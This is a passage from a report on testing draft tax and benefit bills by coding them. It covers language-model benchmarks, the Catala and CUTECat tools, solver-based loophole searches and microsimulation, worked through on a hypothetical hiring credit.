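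*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) had models translate tax statutes and the facts of individual cases into logic programs. With no expert translation to copy from, all the larger models solved at least 10 percent of the cases. OpenAI's o3 did better this way than in any other setup.

By late 2026 the scores were much higher. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, gave models US tax forms and instructions, had them write programs to fill in the forms, and graded the programs on 51 returns that accountants had prepared separately. The table shows the share of returns the programs got entirely correct.

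| Model | Calculates the return itself | Writes the program once | Revises the program after running it | Repairs single lines against practice returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |

Every model in the table did better by writing a program than by doing the arithmetic itself. The last column shows results for the researchers' method, which compares each line of the form with a correct practice return and rewrites only the lines that differ. GPT-6 got a perfect score with both this method and ordinary debugging, but ordinary debugging worked better for the other three models.

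A drafting team can't expect the same accuracy, because a tax form is much easier to code than a statute. For a tax form, officials have already interpreted the law and broken it into numbered steps, and coders can check their work against thousands of finished returns. A bill has neither, so the team would have to write the practice cases itself, and whoever writes them may misread the bill in the same way as the coder.

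Bae measured how misleading such a comparison can be. Under Korean law, a company's status as a small or medium-sized enterprise depends on a statute, a decree, its annexes and its transitional clauses. Four language models wrote programs to determine this status. Bae compared the results with those of a program he or she had coded by hand and with 10,901 statements of status in the annual reports of 1,677 listed companies. When the prompt included the relevant provisions, programs by Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Bae's program 99 percent of the time, but both matched the companies' statements only 89 percent of the time.

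The companies assess themselves, and some may be wrong. Bae's version also left out the tests of whether a company is independent of a larger group, which seem to account for about a third of the disagreements. Still, a score of 99 percent mostly meant that the model read the law the way Bae did. Even with no legal text in the prompt, Gemini's programs matched 87 percent of the statements, so most cases were easy and the average doesn't show how the programs did on the difficult ones.

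Transitional clauses were among the difficult ones. For 2015 to 2017, adding one temporary provision and a related limit raised the agreement of Bae's program from 83–86 percent to about 90 percent. A team that codes only the main text of a bill would miss such provisions.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, describe a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. They had nine language models each code the same ten provisions of EU law as trees of yes-or-no conditions. Software then searched for every combination of facts on which two versions gave different results, and a model turned selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to read. Versions with nearly the same structure still disagreed on many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act lets police use a system that sorts people by race from biometric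 data, a point on which legal commentators also disagree.

A drafting team could do this with a bill and ask the sponsors about each disagreement. The method would miss errors that all the models share. It also relies on a language model to match up the conditions in different versions, and Vernie and Grabmair could check only that the matching was consistent, not that it was right.

### Who settles the open questions

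Critics of rules as code object that the coder ends up deciding matters that belong to legislators and courts. Bae cites a 2026 study in which Coppola coded competing readings of Italy's electoral law and applied them to the 2022 vote. The elected deputies differed between readings, and only one reading reproduced the official result. In an earlier Australian experiment, coders with legal training coded the Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Vernie and Grabmair add that when a language model does the coding, a reviewer can't see why it chose one reading over another.

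In 2021, a group of New Zealand researchers raised a constitutional version of the objection, arguing that if Parliament enacted code as law, it would weaken the courts' role in interpretation and give too much power to the executive, according to Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future*. Only a minority of supporters think the code should be the official source of the law, according to the Jersey Legislative Drafting Office. Most regard it as explanatory material beside the enacted text.

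Supporters reply that somebody will have to answer these questions anyway, and that coding during drafting puts them to people who can still change the text. A 2014 Korean decree left one such question open. It let companies that had outgrown new size limits keep their small-company status until March 31, 2018, and added that these companies would not get the usual three-year grace period. This could mean that they had no grace period until that date, or that they would never have one. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles it. Of the 78 companies affected, 51 mostly reported their status as if the grace period was gone for good, and 26 mostly reported it as if they could still get one. Nearly all the reports that took the minority reading repeated a sentence from an earlier year, so those companies may not have noticed the question.

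Anyone who had coded the decree in 2014 would have noticed the question, because the program must return a result for April 1, 2018. The drafters could have answered it with a few more words.

The questions that come up in coding a draft are useful only if they reach the drafters. A coder who picks a reading without asking them has interpreted the law as a judge would, but with nobody to review the decision. Sponsors may also want to leave a term open for the courts, in which case the code should take it as an input rather than define it. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter quoted on this point by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, wants coders to be able to trace everything in the code to the legislation and to add no assumptions about procedure.

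A team that codes a bill only to test it can discard the program after the vote. If an agency keeps the program to process claims, the coder's choices that remain in it, including any bias introduced in translation, will determine what applicants receive until somebody challenges a decision.

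## Checking coded law for gaps and profitable plans

Once a bill is written as code, a program can search it for problems that nobody thought to test. Some programs look for cases where the rules produce no result or conflicting results. Others look for lawful plans that pay far more than the sponsors intended. Most of this work concerns taxes and benefits, where the law already consists largely of calculations.

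### A language built around exceptions

Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes in another act. In most programming languages, the programmer has to gather these into one formula, which a lawyer then struggles to match to the text. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a language that keeps the order of the law. The programmer copies one paragraph of the statute into the file, writes its code directly underneath, and moves on to the next. Code for a later paragraph can replace a value set by an earlier one, as long as the programmer marks it as an exception.

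*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses an invented income tax to show what happens when two exceptions apply to the same household. The general rate is 20 percent. Households with an income of $10,000 or less pay 10 percent, and households with three or more children pay 15 percent.

| Household | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, one child | None | 20% |
| $8,000, one child | Low income | 10% |
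| $30,000, three children | Large family | 15% |
| $8,000, three children | Both | Conflict |

In the last case the program stops with an error, because nothing in this law ranks the two exceptions. It would stop even if both gave the same rate. The program also fails when no rule applies. If the 20 percent rate covered only residents, a nonresident with $30,000 and one child would have no rate. Either error can mean that the programmer misread the law or that the law has a gap, and a lawyer has to find out which. To resolve the conflict between the two exceptions, a lawyer might choose the rate that favors the household, and the programmer would then rank the low-income exception first.

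### Tax on the sale of a home

Merigoux and Protzenko's main American example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some or all of the profit people make from selling their home. A lawyer working with them considered it one of the hardest sections in the code.

| Paragraph | Rule | Role in the program |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The profit is tax-free if the seller owned the home, and lived in it, for two of the last five years | General rule |
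| (b)(1) | The tax-free amount can't exceed $250,000 | General cap |
| (b)(2)(A) | The cap is $500,000 for a couple filing jointly if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither used the exemption in the past two years | Exception to the cap |
| (b)(2)(B) | For other couples, the cap is the sum of what each spouse would get if unmarried | Runs the single-person rules twice |
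| (b)(3) | A seller can use the exemption only once in two years | Cancels (a) |
| (b)(4) | A surviving spouse who sells within two years of the death can keep the $500,000 cap | Runs the couple's test for the day before the death |

Suppose the profit is $400,000. A single owner pays tax on $150,000 of it, and a couple who both lived in the house for two years pay nothing. If only one spouse lived there long enough, the other's separate cap is zero, so the couple pay tax on $150,000.

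A qualifying couple meets the conditions of both (b)(1) and (b)(2)(A), which set different caps. The statute resolves this by substituting one figure for the other, and the programmer records that with the word "exception". Without that word, the program would stop and report two values for the cap. The same error in a program written from a new bill would show the drafter that a clause meant to override another lacks the wording to do so.

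Programmers also have to settle matters that the statute leaves implicit, such as whether the two years of ownership must overlap with the two years of residence (they don't have to) and how many days are in two years. Catala has no built-in year, so the programmers wrote 730 days, relying on a separate tax regulation. According to Communications of the ACM, Protzenko and the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky once spent hours on one fine point of a text that Lawsky teaches every year.

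The team needed four two-hour sessions to code about 15 percent of Section 121 this carefully, though that part includes the most complicated exceptions.

Lawyers can miss mistakes in code even when it is placed beside the law. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students a short introduction and the code for paragraph (a), in which they had deliberately reversed a comparison sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, though only two of them had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour course, but the five who missed the error should worry a drafting team more.

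### Errors in official software

Bae mentions a rule missing from OpenFisca. The Catala team found the omission while coding French family benefits, which are spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code. They first ran test cases through their program and the government's online simulator, and the results agreed because no test case included a family with one child in an overseas territory. When the team read the OpenFisca code behind the simulator, they found that it ignored article L755-12, which lifts the income cap for such families. OpenFisca's developers then fixed the error.

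French officials have adopted another of Merigoux's tools for the income tax. The tax administration calculates that tax in M, an in-house programming language from 1990, and Merigoux helped write Mlang, a modern program that translates M into other languages. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) reports that the administration was officially switching to Mlang after trials on its private test cases. A 2026 listing on code.gouv.fr, the government's index of public software, includes Mlang among the administration's own projects. Catala is still in development, and the same index shows that programmers were changing it in late May 2026.

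### Asking a solver for a counterexample

For a formal check, the team writes the property in the same terms as the coded rules. It then gives both to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver searches for a counterexample, a case in which the property is false. On complicated rules, it may run out of time before it finds one or proves that none exists.

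Merigoux, Monat and Gaie (2020), in *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts*, tried this on the French income tax with Z3, a widely used solver. Their prototype derived general properties of the whole calculation, and they suggested that these could add to economists' studies of how the tax redistributes income.

The example bill pays companies with fewer than 50 employees $2,000 per hire. One reasonable property to check is that hiring another person never lowers a company's credit. In the following check, `staff` is the number of employees before any hiring, and everyone hired is still employed on December 31.

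```python
from z3 import Ints, If, Solver

staff, hires = Ints("staff hires")

def credit(staff, hires):
    return If(staff + hires < 50, 2000 * hires, 0)

s = Solver()
s.add(staff == 45, hires >= 0)
s.add(credit(staff, hires + 1) < credit(staff, hires))
print(s.check(), s.model())
```

The second `s.add` line negates the property, so the solver looks for a case where another hire makes the credit smaller. For a company with 45 workers, the only such case is at four hires, when it has 49 employees and gets $8,000. A fifth hire brings it to 50 employees and cuts the credit to zero.

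The property fails for every company that reaches 49 employees after hiring at least one person. Hiring a 50th employee would cost the company $2,000 for each person already hired, so a company that has grown from 9 to 49 employees in a year would lose $80,000.

This cliff is a fault in the bill but not a loophole, because a company that goes over it gains nothing. The loophole is that the company with 45 workers can avoid the cliff by hiring all five people, dismissing one on December 30 and rehiring that person in January. It then has 49 employees on the one day the bill counts them and collects $10,000.

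Better wording can't remove the cliff, because three aims contradict each other: a company with 50 or more employees gets nothing, a smaller one gets something for each hire, and an extra hire never lowers the credit. If a company's fifth hire brings it to 50 employees, it gets nothing for five hires, so it must also get nothing for four, which breaks the second aim. A solver can prove this contradiction too. Counting staff on January 1 would ensure that an extra hire never lowers the credit, but a company that grew from 45 to 60 would then receive $30,000. The sponsors have to decide which aim to give up.

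A second property is that one job earns one credit. The code in the previous section contains names and a headcount but no jobs, so the team has to add jobs before it can state the property. The team also has to choose a period to check. The code pays only once for a name that appears twice in a year, so checking for repeated names within a single year would find no violation. Over two years, the solver can find a case where a bakery with 12 employees hires a baker in March, dismisses her on December 30 and rehires her in January. The bakery receives $2,000 for each year, or $4,000 for one job.

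The bakery could do this every winter, with nearly the same result as if the words "that year" were missing from the bill.

Replacing a worker can also violate the property. If a cook quits and the café hires another, the café gets $4,000 for one job, even though it may not have planned this. The sponsors have to decide whether that case matters, because the solver can't distinguish an honest vacancy from a scheme.

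### From device drivers to statutes

Software companies have long used such tools. In a November column, *Posting Through the Singularity*, the Yale law professor Scott Shapiro (2026) argues that they suit law as well. Shapiro taught a course called Security, Law and Logic with the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac. His main precedent is Microsoft, whose Windows system used to crash partly because of faulty drivers, the programs that connect a computer to printers and other hardware. Microsoft began checking drivers before release with a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible behavior for rule violations. In Shapiro's view, a machine that applies rules more literally than the people who wrote them can find loopholes before lawyers do.

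Shapiro also has a business interest in the idea. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of course notes, describes how Shapiro's company turns the rules for employee benefit plans under Section 125 of the US tax code into formal logic and applies theorem-proving tools to them.

The comparison with drivers is useful for how to run a search but less useful for deciding what to search for. Microsoft could decide by itself what a driver must never do, but legislators may not agree on what a bill must never do. A check is limited by the properties that someone writes down.

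Shapiro raised another difficulty in an interview summarized by ECGI, a corporate governance institute. A machine's logic may be correct but too complicated for people to follow, and its conclusion then starts to resemble an appeal to authority. This matters less for counterexamples, because anybody can check the company with 45 workers by hand. But when a solver reports that no counterexample exists, legislators would have to trust both the proof and the translation behind it.

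### Generating the test cases

CUTECat, the tool in Goutagny's paper, finds gaps and conflicts in Catala programs without requiring users to state a property to check. It runs the program on one case and records which conditions were true or false. Then it reverses the last condition and uses Z3 to find a case that fits the new combination. It repeats this until it has tried every route through the rules.

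The first test case for the invented income tax is a household with no income and no children, which gets the low-income rate. Reversing the condition on children produces a household with no income and three children, and the program reports the conflict. The third household has an income of $10,000.01 and two children, and owes $2,000. The fourth has the same income but three children, and owes $1,500. These four cases cover all the rules.

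Real law produces far more cases. On the coded rules for French housing benefits for renters, CUTECat generated 186,390 in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one conflict. One set of rules covers people who share a flat and another covers people who rent a single bedroom, and the law doesn't specify which applies to roommates who share a bedroom. Merigoux had already found this by hand while coding the benefit and had asked the responsible agencies about it. They considered the situation unlikely and gave no interpretation.

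Goutagny and colleagues tested CUTECat by planting faults in 20 copies of the housing program, where they removed exceptions, duplicated them or reversed conditions. CUTECat found all 20 faults, in about half a second each on average. At that speed, a drafter could recheck a bill after every amendment. But each of these faults makes the program stop with an error, which is what CUTECat looks for. The example bill has one rule and no exceptions, so it can't produce a conflict, and CUTECat would report no error despite the cliff and the rehiring plan.

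The other generated cases have ordinary results, which a lawyer would still need to check against the law. CUTECat makes this easier by preferring round sums of money, but nobody will check 186,390 cases by hand. Some cases are impossible, such as overseas households in a housing zone that seems to exist only in mainland France. A lawyer can supply the facts that rule these out. CUTECat handles dates and lists only partially, and the rehiring plan depends on both.

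### Searching for profitable plans

To catch a plan that breaks no rule, a program needs some measure of what the plan earns. For *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles built a search that uses such a measure and tested it on the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. In outline, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the companies that sell the product, so the profits leave the selling countries as license fees.

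The model describes a corporate group with six kinds of facts:

- the country where a company operates
- the country from which it is managed
- its parent company
- any patent or other intellectual property it owns
- any it rents from another company
- its type, such as operating or holding company

The group can take three actions: create a subsidiary, license the property, or transfer it, but it can make only one transfer. The researchers wrote the legal conditions for each action in Prolog and labeled every rule with its source so they could later see which laws a plan used.

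Revenue is fixed at $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Bermuda has no revenue and serves only as a tax haven. A company that licenses out the property can charge 90 percent of the other company's revenue. The German subsidiary could therefore pay $270 million to the Dutch company, which could pass on $243 million. If Germany lets the subsidiary deduct the fee, only $30 million remains taxable there. In the model, the company takes the largest tax reduction when several apply.

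The program scores each plan by what the group keeps:

*u = p − φ*

Here *p* is the group's total profit after tax and *φ* is the cost of setting up the structure. The researchers also prove that if profit depends only on the final structure and the cost rises with each step, the shortest route to that structure scores best. This lets them remove unnecessary steps, which real companies sometimes add to disguise what they are doing.

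The search starts with the parent company and builds plans one action at a time. In each round it extends 1,000 partial plans, picked at random with a preference for short plans and profitable ones. The weight on shortness is 1/(1 + 0.01*t*) in round *t* and the rest goes to profit, so profit has no weight at the start and a third of the weight by round 50. The researchers kept the search broad because they wanted ordinary plans to compare with the best ones.

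They then kept only the plans that earned revenue in all four countries and ranked them by score. All of these plans do the same business, so their scores should be almost equal if tax law treats them alike. Instead, the scores fell in sharp steps. The researchers split the plans into four groups at the steps and counted how often each law reduced the tax in each group. The table shows the average number of uses per plan.

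| Law | Most profitable group | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Corporate Income Tax Act 1969 | 2.95 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Article 8c of the same act | 2.95 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| EU Interest and Royalties Directive | 1.67 | 3.85 | 0.96 | 4.07 |
| US deduction for business expenses | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.16 |
| US "check-the-box" rules on classifying companies | 6.16 | 5.24 | 5.13 | 5.30 |

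The check-the-box rules come up most often in every group, so they don't explain the difference in profit. The best plans, though, use the two Dutch provisions about five times as often as any other group does. These provisions concern dealings with low-tax places such as Bermuda, and those dealings are the Dutch part of the scheme. The two provisions have identical counts, so the table can't show whether one matters more.

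The counts were less helpful for the Irish part. The rule that places a company where its managers are was more common in the best plans, but not by enough to identify a loophole. The researchers therefore had another program learn what the most profitable plans had in common. The strongest links it found were an Irish company managed from Bermuda that rents the property to a Dutch one, which rents it on to the others. The learned rules caught about 67 percent of the most profitable plans, and 83 percent of the plans they flagged belonged to that group. (The paper gives the 67 percent as the rate for the other plans, but only this reading fits its remaining figures.)

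Tax lawyers already knew this scheme. The researchers chose the laws by hand and included only the three actions that the scheme needs, whereas an adviser reading a new bill doesn't start with such a short list. The experiment does show that a search can find the combination and identify the provisions responsible without anyone marking them as suspicious. Finding an unknown loophole would require coding many more laws, which Fratrič and colleagues consider the main obstacle. The models they tested in 2025 didn't code laws well enough, though newer ones have improved greatly on tax forms. The prototype also doesn't propose changes to the law. Its developers advise policymakers to restrict only the most serious schemes, since a broader rule could affect companies that comply.

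The same search could work on the example bill. The facts would be the names on the payroll on each date, the actions would be hiring, dismissing and rehiring, and the score would be the credit minus the cost of each action. Among plans that leave a bakery with the same 13 employees after two years, most would earn $2,000, but the rehiring plan would earn $4,000. That jump in the ranking would reveal the fault even if nobody had thought of the property "one job earns one credit". Someone would still have to judge, based on the bill's purpose, that those bakeries deserve the same amount.

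Tax authorities react to new schemes, but a fixed set of rules does not. *Detecting Tax Evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) simulated this reaction with a program that kept a population of tax schemes and a population of audit rules, and repeatedly selected, combined and altered the best of each. Schemes scored well if they saved tax without attracting an audit, and audit rules scored well if they caught schemes. The results moved in cycles, with a new kind of scheme emerging as the audit rules adapted to the previous one. The paper deals with enforcement rather than drafting, and it also covers unlawful evasion. But its results suggest that a team should search again after each repair, because closing one loophole can make another worth using.

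### What a search leaves out

Coding the law takes the most work. Merigoux and colleagues thought a small team of lawyers and programmers could code the whole US tax code in a few years. A committee can't wait that long, but it needs to code only the bill and the older provisions the bill depends on. Language models can speed up the coding, but then somebody has to review the code, and the law students' test suggests that reviewers miss problems.

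Vague terms cause a different problem, because a solver can't decide whether a courier is an employee. It can, however, treat the answer as unknown and report the cases where it changes the result. Suppose a company has 47 undisputed employees, four of them hired this year, and three couriers. If the couriers count, the company has 50 employees and gets nothing. Otherwise it gets $8,000. The sponsors can then settle that case, or leave it to the courts knowing what depends on it. The method works poorly for laws that consist mostly of such judgments. The official introduction to Catala urges caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits.

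A search can't use a law that nobody has coded. Even a perfect model of the 2017 federal tax bill would have missed the charitable-gift workaround for the $10,000 cap on state and local tax deductions, because states had not yet passed the tax credits it relied on.

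## Running the draft on a simulated population

A solver can prove that some company gains by dismissing a worker on December 30, but it can't show the sponsors how many companies are in that position or what they would cost. Microsimulation, which runs the coded rule on a sample of companies or people, can help with both. Governments have long used it to estimate the cost of tax and benefit bills and to see who gains and who loses. It seldom finds a loophole by itself, but it can estimate the cost of one already found.

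### From sample to total

A simulated population is built from survey or tax records. EUROMOD, a tax and benefit model for the 27 EU countries, uses a survey of incomes and living conditions, according to the European Commission's *EUROMOD Microsimulation*. Two American models, compared in the Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026), start from a file of 2015 tax returns. Modelers have to "age" these old records, which means adjusting them to resemble today's taxpayers, and estimate whatever the returns left out.

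Each record carries a weight, which is the number of real companies or people it represents. The program calculates what each one owes under existing law and under the bill, multiplies the difference by the weight, and adds up the results:

*ΔR = Σ wᵢ (Nᵢ − Oᵢ)*

Here *ΔR* is the change in government revenue, *wᵢ* is the weight of record *i*, and *Nᵢ* and *Oᵢ* are its liabilities under the new and the old law.

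Suppose a sample for the example bill, which pays $2,000 per hire, contains 65 companies that are hiring, each with a weight of 100.

| Records | Real companies | What they do | Change in liability, each | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6,000 | Small companies, hire three people each | −$6,000 | −$36 million |
| 5 | 500 | Have 47 workers, hire five people each | $0 | $0 |

The bill costs $36 million. The companies in the second row end the year with 52 workers and get nothing.

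Only five records represent the companies near the limit. If the sample had happened to include eight, the estimate would have been 800 companies instead of 500, so a team studying a threshold needs plenty of records close to it. Most established models cover households, but testing a bill about employers requires company records. In September 2025 PolicyEngine (2025), a nonprofit that builds open-source models, posted results from a new model of firms. It estimated that raising the £90,000 sales threshold for British value-added tax to £100,000 would cost £370 million in 2026–27, and that raising it to £120,000 would cost £1.1 billion.

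### Static and behavioral estimates

The $36 million is a static estimate, calculated as if nobody would change their conduct because of the bill. In a behavioral estimate, modelers make assumptions about how people will respond.

An owner with 47 workers who reads the bill can see that hiring five people earns nothing, while hiring two earns $4,000. If 100 of the 500 companies stop at two, the government pays them $0.4 million under a bill meant to add jobs, and they make 300 fewer hires. The total cost rises to $36.4 million.

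The static estimate assumes that nobody responds to the bill. In that case, the 6,000 small companies would have hired the same 18,000 people without it, and the credit creates no jobs. Whether the bill achieves its stated purpose therefore depends entirely on the behavioral assumption. Just to make up for the 300 lost hires, 300 of the small companies would each have to hire one more person than they had planned, at a further cost of $0.6 million.

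Economists often express how people respond to a tax change as an elasticity, the percentage change in conduct for each 1 percent change in the tax rate. In the Budget Lab at Yale's model, one of those that CRS compares, the elasticity for capital gains is −0.62. If Congress cut the top rate on those gains from 20 to 18 percent, a cut of one tenth, investors would realize about 6 percent more gains. Revenue from them would then fall by about 4 percent, instead of the 10 percent it would fall if investors didn't respond. With an elasticity of −1, the response would cancel the whole loss.

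The other model, Tax-Calculator from the Policy Simulation Library, shows a loss of $122 billion over ten years, against $220 billion in the Yale model. Tax-Calculator assumes no behavioral response by default, so its loss should be the larger one. CRS attributes the gap to the two models' different estimates of who will have capital gains, which suggests that a careful behavioral assumption doesn't make up for weak data.

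Past reforms are one source for such assumptions. In *Effets budgétaires et redistributifs des mesures socio-fiscales 2026*, an analysis from the Institut des politiques publiques (IPP) in Paris, Duchesne, Garbinti and Josseran (2026) estimated the cost of a more generous tax break for gifts to charities that help people in hardship. Donors can subtract 75 percent of these gifts from their income tax, and the 2026 budget doubled the ceiling for this rate to €2,000. Gifts above the ceiling already earned 66 percent, so moving €1,000 to the higher rate saves a donor only €90. The researchers predicted how many donors would do so from the response to a higher ceiling in 2020, and put the cost at €2 million.

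The sponsors of the example bill have no precedent as good as that, because nobody knows how many jobs Washington State's similar credit caused.

### Models in use before a vote

EUROMOD is a static model, which its developers test on single cases and against official totals. The Commission's research center runs it with national teams to assess reforms, including proposed ones. Sutherland and Figari (2013), in *EUROMOD*, present its single framework for all the countries as its main distinguishing feature because it makes the results comparable. Users can also run the rules on invented households. Raising a family's income step by step is a simple way to look for a cliff, the point where a benefit vanishes.

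In the United States, the Joint Committee on Taxation makes its official estimates with recent confidential tax data. Its staff explained in 2005 that an estimate generally goes only to the member who asked for it. The committee publishes an estimate when, for example, a tax bill is about to reach the floor. Members can therefore test ideas in private, but outside experts who might spot a tax avoidance plan see the figures late.

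CRS has recently begun using the Yale model and Tax-Calculator to help congressional offices earlier in the process, when an official estimate may not exist yet, but its results have no official standing. According to *Our Mission*, the Penn Wharton Budget Model offers policymakers a "sandbox" for ideas not yet drafted and also projects effects on wages and interest rates. PolicyEngine's American model covers federal income taxes, major benefits and state income taxes, and anyone can run it in a browser, according to the Digital Government Hub. Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues (2026), in *policyengine*, present the software as a general tool for analyzing tax and benefit policy.

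Members of the French National Assembly can use a tax and benefit simulator to compare current law, the government's bill and their own amendment. The Assembly's LexImpact team of economists, developers and data scientists maintains the simulator, which is built on OpenFisca. According to *From Paris*, a newsletter article about the team, members needed quick estimates for their amendments, and the government's answers could take weeks. OpenFisca dates the first version to 2019 and describes it as able to test a reform on the whole French population within a few seconds.

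The simulation is fast because many budget amendments only change a number. In *French State Budget Simulation*, code published by the LexImpact team, the sample amendment is a single line that sets one tax rate to 6.8 percent. An amendment with a new condition takes longer because somebody has to code the condition and find data for it.

In the presentation *Les débats budgétaires*, Lombard (2026), an official on the Assembly's finance committee staff, explains that staff use the calculations to analyze the articles of the budget bill before the committee meets. They then estimate the effects of amendments, both in committee and on the floor. Official impact assessments can't keep up with these amendments. Duchesne and colleagues point out that the annexes to the 2026 budget bill contained no assessment for a large part of the final budget, because nobody had planned those measures when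 the government prepared the bill.

So far, AI has been used more for tasks around these models than in their calculations. LexImpact keeps it out of the core calculations because parliament needs results that anyone can reproduce, and AI output varies. *From Paris* reports that the team was testing AI to detect changes in the law and flag figures that might need updating, with a person checking. The Assemblée nationale's (2026) review of its AI needs lists a coding assistant among the requests from the department that houses LexImpact. Since late 2025, a language model there has also summarized amendments in one sentence each, at 60 a minute. The summaries help staff who face tens of thousands of amendments in some years, but they don't estimate the amendments' effects. Live costing of adopted amendments was still an idea when Lombard listed it in July 2026.

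PolicyEngine's developers have used AI to explain results in plain language. AI coding assistants may matter more for testing bills, because the need to code unfamiliar clauses keeps simulators from producing results within an hour.

### Side effects of a bill

Microsimulation is good at catching how a change to one rule affects another. Social Security tax in the United States applies only to earnings up to $184,500. CRS modeled removing this limit. Payroll tax revenue rose by $2.8 trillion over ten years in the Yale model and $2.9 trillion in Tax-Calculator, while income tax revenue fell by $412 billion and $37 billion respectively.

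Part of the fall comes from the law itself, which lets self-employed people deduct half of their payroll tax from their income. The rest comes from the Yale model's assumption that employers offset their share of the tax by cutting wages and benefits, which leaves less income to tax. The Congressional Budget Office and the Joint Committee on Taxation assume something similar. In the Yale model, a drafter who counted only the payroll tax would overstate the gain by about 17 percent.

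Unlike that exercise, a French simulation concerned a real budget. In June 2025, while the government was preparing its 2026 budget, IPP (2025) simulated a one-year freeze of pensions, benefits and income tax bands, which normally rise with prices. The freeze would improve the budget balance by €5.7 billion. It would take a larger share of income from poorer households, although households at every income level would lose something. The government still included a freeze on pensions and some benefits in its bills. According to the OFCE, a French economic research institute, the freeze was later dropped along with several other measures. Nothing shows that the simulation was the reason, and many people oppose pension freezes anyway.

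A simulation of only the first year can miss later losses. French families with two or more children used to get a supplement of up to €75 a month for most children over 14. Parliament raised the age to 18, but only for children born from spring 2012 onward. In 2026 the change affects only families with a 14-year-old and saves €250 million. By 2030 it will save about €1 billion a year. The poorest 15 percent of people will then lose between 0.1 and 0.5 percent of their living standard on average, even after an increase in a benefit for low-paid workers. Duchesne and colleagues published these figures after the budget had passed. A team testing a draft could produce similar figures earlier by running the coded rules for the year the last transitional clause expires.

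### Conduct that the records don't contain

A loophole is harder to catch than a side effect, because the records describe what people did under the old law. Before the example bill, no bakery had a reason to dismiss and rehire a baker every winter. A sample from that time contains no bakery that did this, and an annual headcount wouldn't reveal the practice anyway.

The American models have this problem with one of the provisions that the tax professors attacked in 2017, the 20 percent deduction for owners of pass-through businesses. The deduction took effect in 2018, but the tax returns in the file date from 2015, before anyone had rearranged a business to qualify. The returns also lack facts about each business that determine the size of the deduction. When CRS asked what it would cost to raise the deduction to 25 percent, the Yale model estimated $199 billion over ten years and Tax-Calculator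 estimated $67 billion. For a simple increase in the top income tax rate, the two models' estimates were $459 billion and $465 billion.

EUROMOD simulations usually assume that people obey the tax law and claim every benefit they are entitled to. Some country versions include an adjustment for evasion, which wouldn't capture avoidance.

The tax professors suspected that the official estimates for the 2017 law overlooked some avoidance. Figures are available for a more recent case in France. Its 2025 budget created a minimum income tax of 20 percent for single people with incomes above €250,000 and couples above €500,000. The government expected the tax to raise about €2 billion. Taxpayers had to pay 95 percent of what they would owe in December 2025, but the treasury received less than €400 million.

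Duchesne and colleagues tried to account for the gap. Their static estimate, with newer data, was €1.8 billion. The law counts only a quarter of "exceptional" income, a category that earlier tax returns don't identify. Treating every capital gain under France's flat tax as exceptional, which almost certainly goes too far, lowered the estimate to €1.2 billion, still three times the revenue collected. Some taxpayers may have miscalculated, though a 20 percent surcharge on large underpayments gave them a reason to be careful. Others may have brought income forward, postponed it, or taken it in a different form.

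The last possibility can make a tax lose money. For example, a hypothetical business owner plans to pay herself €1 million in dividends. France charges a flat 12.8 percent income tax on them, or €128,000. Leaving other taxes aside, the new minimum adds €72,000, which a static estimate would include as revenue. If she leaves the money in the company instead, the state collects neither amount that year, so the minimum tax has cost it €128,000.

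In slides accompanying the analysis, Duchesne and colleagues conclude that several causes combined to produce the shortfall and that taxpayers' responses also affected other taxes. They need the returns for 2025 to separate the causes, so nobody can yet say how much of the shortfall is avoidance. IPP had warned in 2025 that people would probably respond and that the tax would raise less than the static figure, but it couldn't estimate how much less. The government cut its own forecast for 2026 to €700 million.

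### Adding a plan to the model

Once someone has found a plan, a team can add it to the simulation. The team first selects the records of companies that could use the plan and changes them to show what those companies would do. It then subtracts the plan's expenses and risks, such as an adviser's fee or the chance that a dismissed worker won't come back, and drops the companies that wouldn't gain. Finally, it makes an assumption about what share of the remaining companies would use the plan.

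The two plans already found in the example bill can be added to the simulation this way. A company with 47 workers that hires five people and dismisses three of them over New Year collects $10,000. A small company that dismisses its three new workers and rehires them in January collects another $6,000. The first plan costs the government money in the first year, and the second costs it money from the next year on. The table leaves out the companies' own costs.

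| Share of companies that use the plan | Dismissing workers to stay under 50 (500 companies) | Rehiring last year's workers (6,000 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | $0.5 million | $3.6 million |
| Four in ten | $2 million | $14.4 million |
| All | $5 million | $36 million |

The shares are guesses, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. Even if every company near the limit used the first plan, the second would cost more once one in seven small companies used it. Drafters with time for only one repair should block the second plan. A plan that takes more effort, such as splitting a company in two, would attract fewer users and need its own cost estimate.

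Reporting the whole range is more honest than choosing one share. Where a similar plan has appeared before, its history can narrow the range, as the 2020 reform did for French charitable gifts. A simulation includes only the plans somebody has put into it. Those plans have to come from lawyers, a search for profitable plans in the coded law, or a language model that reads the bill.

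## Asking language models to find loopholes

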